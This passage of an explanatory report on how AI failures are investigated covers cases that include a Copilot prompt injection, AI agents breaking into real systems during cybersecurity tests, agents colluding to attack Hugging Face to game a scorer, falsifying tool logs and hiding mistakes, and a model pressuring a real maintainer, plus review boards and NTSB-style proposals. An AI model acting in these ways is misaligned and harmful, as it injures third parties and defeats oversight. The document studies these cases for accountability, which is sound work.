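| Contextual | Copilot had access to an inbox containing the attacker's email | Which kinds of email would cause the failure | Activity logs, including the email and intermediate prompts |
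| Cognitive | Copilot followed the hidden instructions | Whether it mistook them for the user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway | The model's reasoning traces |

The right repair depends on the unknown in the last row. If Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's, Microsoft could mark text from emails more clearly as untrusted. If it correctly distinguished them from the user's and complied anyway, better marking would probably not be enough. The reasoning traces could help settle which happened, but Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision.

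They ask developers to keep activity logs for every component, records of each version and what changed in it, and details of the tools an agent used. These details include how the agent got access to each tool and the tool's state before and afterwards. Incident reports could contain redacted extracts, and investigators could request the full records. In severe cases, investigators might also need the same version of the model to replay the incident.

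Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for longer from the start when agents handle money or other risky work. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, which may make a full review impossible.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic investigated its Claude models after users complained in the summer of 2025 that they were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

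| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers meant for much longer texts | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word could drop out of consideration | Rollbacks from 4 September |

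At first, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers accidentally increased that share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The share of users who got at least one bad answer was far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at a steady 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of this if each request were independent. But follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some people got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. On Google's cloud platform, misrouting affected fewer than four requests in a million.

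The word-selection fault shows why reviewers should look beyond the trigger. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and chooses among the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most likely piece was sometimes missing from the options, and they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely pieces. Restoring it would have removed the symptoms and left that fault in place.

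Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month because the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the decline look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

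Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems, where they could catch misrouting. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting privacy.

The account is unusually detailed about causes. But the published changes have no named owners or deadlines, and several are promises, so outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic kept them.

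### Searching old records

A failure at one company can also show another what to look for in its own records. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching old cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour, and it identified three break-ins the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the company's records for about three months.

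In all three cases, the model's task was to break into a fictional system and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four test runs it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.
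- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public registry of software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, from which it stole credentials.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, monitored the logs live or read the records more thoroughly. It cited a blameless culture and planned the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This probably made cooperation with Irregular easier, although readers do not learn which company made the original mistake. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the break-ins, whereas OpenAI took much longer to warn Services Australia.

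Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. Its own evidence is more mixed. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but did not stop. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the program to the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendar showed the year 2026. Only the research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic published these details, so readers can disagree with its judgment.

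Early accounts of this kind are provisional. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later gave fuller accounts showing that their incidents had gone further than they first said.

OpenAI has published individual cases since September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October, most from May or June. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided and spent money from it on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September, at least 67 days later.

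A review can also find causes of future failures. In another case, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Training on such scores could encourage the same behaviour. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked live internet access during training and testing.

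OpenAI warned that these cases do not show how often its models misbehave. One report does include rates, based on the summaries that agents write so they can continue a long task. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%. The drop is encouraging if OpenAI's monitor recognised such instructions equally well in both models.

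### Internal review boards

A standing board can keep track of lessons from many failures, while a team formed for one review usually breaks up afterwards. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) is an early study of how such boards worked. It is based on interviews between July and September 2023 with 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, universities, government and non-profits.

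Eight of the 17 interviewees described a board that reviewed algorithms, including everyone interviewed from the health sector and from financial companies. Members included privacy officers, statisticians, doctors and lawyers. Five boards could approve or stop a project, while the other three could only advise. Approval could be nearly instant for a simple, low-risk project in finance, but the whole process could take more than a year at one health organisation.

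Ten interviewees said that success depended on connecting AI governance to the organisation's existing procedures, such as financial risk management. Six mentioned support from leaders, and six mentioned an existing habit of following regulations. The most common obstacle, which 13 raised, was the conflict with profit. Seven said that others saw AI governance as losing money because it slowed development.

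These are opinions about what works, and Hadley and colleagues did not measure whether the boards prevented failures. They also chose people likely to take part in governing AI, who may think better of boards than their colleagues do. Almost nobody could define success. One financial organisation pointed to the absence of public failures, which could also be due to luck. Another counted overdue findings, a more useful measure because it shows whether people are making the repairs they promised.

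The boards mainly examined algorithms before or during release. To learn from failures as well, they would need a regular supply of cases and the authority to assign repairs. Mui and colleagues want hospitals to give their review groups both.

### Hospital meetings about AI failures

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, in which they discuss complications and deaths to learn how to prevent similar ones. Mui and colleagues propose adapting these meetings to errors and near misses involving AI. Clinicians would report the basic facts, and investigators would add technical details such as the model's version and its logs. The group would then classify the case and assign a fix.

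One of their examples concerns methotrexate, a drug that patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week. A new patient's records do not say how often she takes it, and her pill bottle says daily. An AI model recommends a daily refill, which could poison her. The reviewers separate the case into four parts:

- The trigger is the incomplete record together with the incorrect label.
- The mechanism is the model's acceptance of the label without recognising a well-known danger.
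- The effect on care is an unsafe recommendation that a doctor might follow.
- The repairs include an automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills.

The group would include experts in medicine, health data, patient safety and hospital operations, with pharmacists or other specialists when needed. It would be independent of the people who develop or sell the AI system and report to the hospital's safety or quality committee. Each review would produce a short summary, a classification, a repair with a named owner, and a plan for checking the repair. The group would need rules on when to alert the hospital's leaders, the vendor or regulators.

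Legal protection could make participants more open. If a hospital holds the reviews within a recognised patient safety system, US law may protect the material they produce, generally by keeping it out of lawsuits. This protection does not cover the patient's ordinary medical records. AI developers usually have no comparable system.

Hospitals often buy their AI systems, and the vendor may hold the logs or may change the model without keeping the old version available. Mui and colleagues propose completing the review anyway and treating the missing records as a weakness to repair. A hospital could then demand better logs in its next contract. But the review meetings would miss cases in which nobody realised that AI had played a part.

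Two clinicians independently classified five example cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence because the cases were illustrations and the clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals still need to test the method on new cases.

### The limits of reviewing oneself

An organisation that reviews its own failures chooses where to look for them. Anthropic's search covered cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. This was a sensible response to the Hugging Face attack, but it would not have found, for example, a coding agent that hid mistakes from customers. Ezell and colleagues note that developers' methods for analysing incidents are mostly private, follow no common standard and get no outside check.

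The organisation also chooses what to publish. OpenAI gives priority to new kinds of behaviour, important changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). These criteria are good for informing researchers but can leave out a familiar problem that keeps happening. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the posts on the German wiki partly because they resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public. It could make its selection easier to judge by publishing how many cases its staff flagged, investigated and withheld.

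METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that many public accounts of incidents contain too little information to interpret easily. Some safety researchers doubt that voluntary disclosure is enough. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that expanding existing transparency laws would be a more lasting solution.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge decisions fairly. A reviewer who knows that an alert preceded a disaster may think anyone should have acted on it. But if staff received 200 similar alerts that month and the other 199 were harmless, the right decision was much less obvious. Reviewers can mix the alert with 20 of the harmless ones and show them to colleagues who do not know the outcome. If most colleagues would also have let the work continue, the company should probably improve the alerts or the rules before it criticises the person on duty.

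A review also needs many of the same people as the next release. Suppose a team of eight has four weeks until a launch, and a review would take three of them two weeks. That is 30 of the team's 160 working days, or nearly a fifth. A manager could save most of those days by ending the review as soon as the reviewers find what triggered the failure, and the launch would still look like a success.

Hadley and colleagues heard of similar pressures. One interviewee struggled to get timely work from volunteer review board members, whose main jobs came first. Another said that staff who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, since the usual performance measures do not count the failures that staff prevent. A company can set aside a few reviewers who do not work on the next release. They would have more time but would still need help from the engineers who built the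 system.

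## What outside investigators have been able to examine

Outside investigators aren't preparing a release and have less reason to protect the people who made the decisions. But they usually depend on the developer for evidence, and the developer can choose which records to share. OpenAI faced that choice after the Hugging Face attack, when it invited three outsiders to study what its agents had done.

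### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits in August because their drafts had exposed gaps in the data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts selected this way are useful for reconstructing an attack, but they can't be used to estimate what share of agents took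 part, because they leave out most of the agents that stayed away. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the shared message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts.

The investigators also received a copy of the board and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Their agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. It also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The agreement left out:

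- the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May;
- the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked.

Because of the last exclusion, METR studied the agents' conduct but not the company's. It did not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June or restarted it on 7 July, and the slow shutdown of 19 July fell outside the period it reviewed. The public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

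### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents, or 58%, went on to attack Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, but about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

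According to the report, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the hacking test's automatic scorer worked. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs could not be broken in the way the instructions required, and agents with these impossible tasks looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

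OpenAI had never set up that check, so much of the agents' effort went into defeating a safeguard that did not exist. METR's evidence suggests that the fix should include removing impossible tasks from the tests. A company that thought its agents were stealing answers might only restrict access to the answers.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help the group. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others.

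The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of tool use in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, which is a problem for any review based on logs. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, apparently aimed at the scorer and not at people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification.

### How sure they were

METR checked whether its data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity on the board, measured by who wrote the messages, and a bit over 90% after allowing for missing pieces of transcripts. But even if investigators trace all 100 messages in such a sample, as many as 3% of all messages could still come from agents they don't know about.

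Understanding the transcripts was harder than collecting them. Many were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need more than 30 years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading.

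METR's AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

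The counts are more reliable than the descriptions of what individual agents intended, because the investigators could test the counts against samples. Getting a second opinion from another company's model might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. Running a model with published weights on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that.

### The dispute over the terms

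Critics in online discussions objected that three people and seven questions were far too few for an incident in which agents had gained administrator-level control of OpenAI's systems. Some rejected the word "independent" because OpenAI chose the dates, could remove text and could decline to invite METR next time, while still getting credit for openness. These critics wanted investigators to have editorial freedom, and some wanted laws requiring companies to admit them after serious incidents.

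OpenAI had considerable control over the text of METR's public report. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

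A harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and METR also acknowledged that this concern influenced some decisions during drafting. It stands by its substantive claims.

Defenders answered that a limited inquiry was much better than the company's account alone. OpenAI had let outsiders in during its own investigation and had supplied more data when they found gaps. It also drew on METR's work for its own report. Much of what the critics knew about the inquiry's limits came from METR, which described them at length.

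The published findings give some reason to think that OpenAI did not use redactions to hide embarrassing facts, since they include 700 attacking agents, falsified records and a test full of impossible tasks. But the investigation's narrow scope was a more serious limit than the redactions, because a company can also keep embarrassing facts out of a report by not letting investigators ask about them.

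### Replaying an incident

METR could read the reasons agents gave for their actions, but it could not test whether those were the real reasons. Testing this would have required the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

The UK's AISI did have the model it needed when it investigated an incident in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. AISI had been testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 and other models, with internet access deliberately switched on and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment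 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The model's written reasoning described the people it was targeting as simulated, so a reader of the record might conclude it had made an honest mistake.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI. The researchers produced a summary as of the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, like those agents write to continue a long task. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied realistic responses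 from websites and tools so that nothing reached the internet. They also asked the model separately whether the attack would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it went on attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%. If a mistaken belief had been the only cause of the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped the model.

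Most of the other models they tested in this way also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said it would do harm.

### What replay adds to the records

A record shows one outcome under one set of conditions. A replay lets investigators change a single condition, repeat the run many times and compare the results:

effect of a change = attack rate with the change − attack rate without it

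Anthropic ran its own replays of the AISI incident and published them on the same day, 23 October. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them. When Anthropic first edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model gave up in 2% of replays, or 5% if Anthropic inserted evidence that the people were real.

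A warning worked for Anthropic, while 16 facts did not work for AISI. But AISI's explicit instruction not to attack reduced the rate to 12%, close to Anthropic's 13%. The model may respond to a direct warning or order but often fail to act on facts that imply the same thing. The timing of the edits may matter too. When an agent is in the middle of an attack, the developer's staff should stop it from outside, because telling it about the harm will rarely be enough.

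AISI and Anthropic made separate analyses, although Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* calls the work a joint review. The two discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two isolated studies would have been. Kumari also reports that three other models began the attack in 0–13% of Anthropic's replays, which suggests that the situation alone does not explain what Mythos 5 did.

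Replay had already changed Anthropic's mind about the break-ins it disclosed in July. In September, Anthropic withdrew its judgement that they were closer to an operational failure, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model said it believed. The new experiments pointed to different causes in the three cases:

- Mythos 5, which had uploaded the malicious program, kept taking harmful actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
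- Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented much of the damage in its case.
- The research model, the only one that had stopped by itself, carried on in most replays, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

The third case shows why a single record can mislead even when it is complete. A reviewer who read only that transcript could have cited the research model as an example of a safeguard that worked.

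Replays have weaknesses of their own. A model may behave better because it recognises the simulation, as it may in any test. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays for this reason. Opus 5.5 never attacked in them, but AISI thinks this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. Investigators also need the same version of the model that caused the incident, so OpenAI hindered them by locking its model away. That was understandable after such an attack, but OpenAI could have let investigators run the model under guard in an isolated environment.

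Replay also cannot show how a model acquired a tendency. AISI did not investigate that question because answering it would require detailed information about training. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5, but could not identify a single root cause. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem.

### Who had access to what

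| Access | What it helps to establish | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | UK AISI on its own test | Anthropic on its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | What happened | Most, for about one week | Yes, including the model's full reasoning | Yes |
| Staff | Who knew and decided what | Nine researchers | Its own staff, and talks with Anthropic's researchers | Yes |
| Model | Why it acted as it did | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents | Yes | Yes |
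| Training data | How the tendency arose | No | No | Yes |
| Freedom to publish | What others can learn | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Published its own report, with sensitive details removed | Yes |

Only Anthropic had every kind of access, and it was assessing its own models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This would fill the two largest gaps in METR's own access.

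AISI was independent of Anthropic but was involved in the incident, because it had left the internet connection on. The attack could not have reached anyone without that connection. A study of the model's alignment doesn't settle how much the test was to blame. AISI published separate work on its security and is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.

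METR also has an agreement, on wider terms than it had at OpenAI, to investigate the incidents that Anthropic itself disclosed. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks rather than six days, and it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic has allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's inquiry, Anthropic staff noticed a set of tests with internet access that the company's July search had missed. The set included a fourth break-in, in January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then extended its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other cases as serious.

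## Proposals for a standing investigation board

Several researchers and lawmakers want a permanent board, independent of developers, to investigate AI failures and issue recommendations. It would resemble the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress made responsible for investigating airline crashes in the United States. An American airline has no say in who investigates its crash or what they can examine, whereas OpenAI chose the outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack and had a say in what those outsiders could examine.

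### How the transportation board works

The NTSB has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three may come from one political party. The agency employs about 400 people and spends roughly $140 million a year.

The NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant events on railways, roads, ships and pipelines and in commercial spaceflight. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and the NTSB leaves nearly all of those crashes to the police. It investigates a few that raise wider questions, such as the early ones involving automated driving.

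NTSB investigators can inspect wreckage, test equipment and copy records, and the board can subpoena documents or testimony. But no agency can employ a specialist in every engine and autopilot, so the NTSB invites manufacturers, operators and unions to join an inquiry as "parties". Their engineers help collect and explain the facts. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB decides what information to release during the inquiry. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash for releasing its own account of the accident. Parties can propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them and the board's five members vote on it.

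A manufacturer's engineers may know about a fault that nobody else would think to ask about, but they work for the company that would have to pay for it. Subpoena power reduces this problem because a company that loses its place in the inquiry must still hand over its records. At OpenAI, METR had help from the company's engineers but no subpoena power.

An inquiry ends with a finding of "probable cause", the explanation that the board's members think the evidence supports best, usually with a list of contributing factors. The board then sends recommendations to particular companies, agencies or states, but it cannot enforce them. The Department of Transportation has to answer within 90 days, but it may refuse if it gives reasons. WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’* (2026) reports that a system that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, recommended by the NTSB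 since 2008, was still not standard. Congress can make recommendations binding. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that a law could refer to the board's report and require the organisations concerned to adopt its recommendations, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026).

The NTSB is separate from the aviation regulator, the FAA, which matters when the regulator contributes to an accident. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and for failing to act on recommendations to move them. An investigator employed by the FAA would have had to publish these findings about their own employer.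 The separation is not complete, because the NTSB also hears appeals from pilots and mariners against regulators' penalties.

The law also bars people who sue for damages after a crash from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence, although they can use much of the factual material its investigators collected. Police and prosecutors conduct their own investigations.

### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

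| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The employee takes the steering wheel |

The sensors picked up Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. At about 44 mph, it covered 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds, and a car needs only about 30 metres to stop once it brakes hard. But the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

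Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake hard. They relied on the employee to react during the pause. They had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

The employee had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. A camera in the car recorded her. Uber's managers could have used such recordings to check whether test drivers were watching the road, but they rarely did. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

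The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road. As contributing factors it listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak oversight of its drivers and its failure to counter the complacency that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests. The board made six recommendations:

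- Uber should finish introducing a system for managing safety.
- Arizona should require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing the risks, and should have experts assess the applications.
- The federal road safety regulator should require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and should evaluate them.
- The association of state motor vehicle agencies should tell other states about the crash and encourage them to require applications too.

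Prosecutors examined the same night to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. They decided in 2019 that Uber had not, and later charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Someone who read only the criminal case might conclude that Uber needed a more attentive driver. The NTSB's report gives Uber and every other company testing such cars reasons to review their recordings, put a second person in the car and let the brakes work.

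The NTSB still investigates such cases. In October 2026 it made six recommendations after finding that an uncrewed government research vessel was hard for others to detect and inadequately monitored. But its mandate covers transport, so it could not investigate a chatbot or an agent that breaks into computers.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has already tried to create a version of the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its 15 members were senior officials and private-sector experts who served part-time alongside their other jobs.

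The board published three reports. The first, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software that a great many other programs use. The board warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. In August 2023 it reported on Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies with fairly simple methods, such as tricking phone companies into transferring a victim's number.

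Its third report, in April 2024, showed what a board can add to a company's own account. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers obtained the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for the theory, but corrected its public statement only after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

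Microsoft cooperated, but it could have refused because the board had no subpoena power. The Biden administration asked Congress to grant the board limited subpoena power in 2023, but Congress did not. The board also did not fully control which cases it reviewed. The president's order had told it to begin with the hack of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates had carried spyware into federal agencies. The board began with the Log4j vulnerability instead and never published a review of SolarWinds.

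The part-time members brought knowledge the government lacked, but they also had conflicts of interest. The deputy chair worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft, and stood aside from the Microsoft review. Each recusal also removes expertise, and a board of people from large technology companies will often have to work without several of its best-informed members. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs examined the board's record and unsettled design in a January 2024 hearing, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

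A year later, on 20 January 2025, the board lost all its members when the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of the department's advisory committees. In his memo, as quoted by ExecutiveGov, he promised to focus future committee work on protecting the homeland. The board was in the middle of its fourth review, of a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and it never published the results. A group of senators asked for the board's return and warned that uncertainty over its future was weakening cyber defences.

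### Designs for an AI board

Shneiderman's proposed national board for algorithms would copy the NTSB's main features and apply them to any important algorithm, including those that set bail or trade shares. He offered the proposal as an outline for others to develop. The Hugging Face attack has since prompted more specific versions.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued in the Guardian in September 2026 for a federal investigator. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their main complaint that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. They want an agency that can compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. In return, developers would get clear rules on what starts an investigation, limits on how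 far it can go beyond the incident, legal protection for some confidential information, and one investigating agency instead of several.

Some of the events of July 2026 support their case. Agents took over parts of OpenAI's own systems, which METR's terms did not cover. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called this probably the most alarming event of the episode, partly because no outsider had publicly assessed how it happened. A board with its own powers could have investigated the takeover.

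*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stronger regime than the NTSB's. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to extreme threats. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without security training to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the developer's documents, and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

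This definition includes near misses that the legal definitions of an incident leave out. The escape of 20 September harmed nobody, but it disproved an assumption in OpenAI's safety case. Ortega's plan would still have missed it because the plan covers only models that are already public, although he notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. The definition also gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer that claims less in its national security case will have fewer incidents to report, so someone has to check that the claims are strong enough.

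Ortega bases his plan partly on aviation, where the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes rules, but he gives both jobs to one agency. That should speed up repairs. But after a second failure, the agency would have to investigate whether its own earlier order had been a mistake.

In July 2026, METR proposed that companies log incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, the investigators would interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. They would judge whether the developer's fixes address the causes, a question that METR's own agreement with OpenAI excluded. Under the plan, a company could still decline an investigation.

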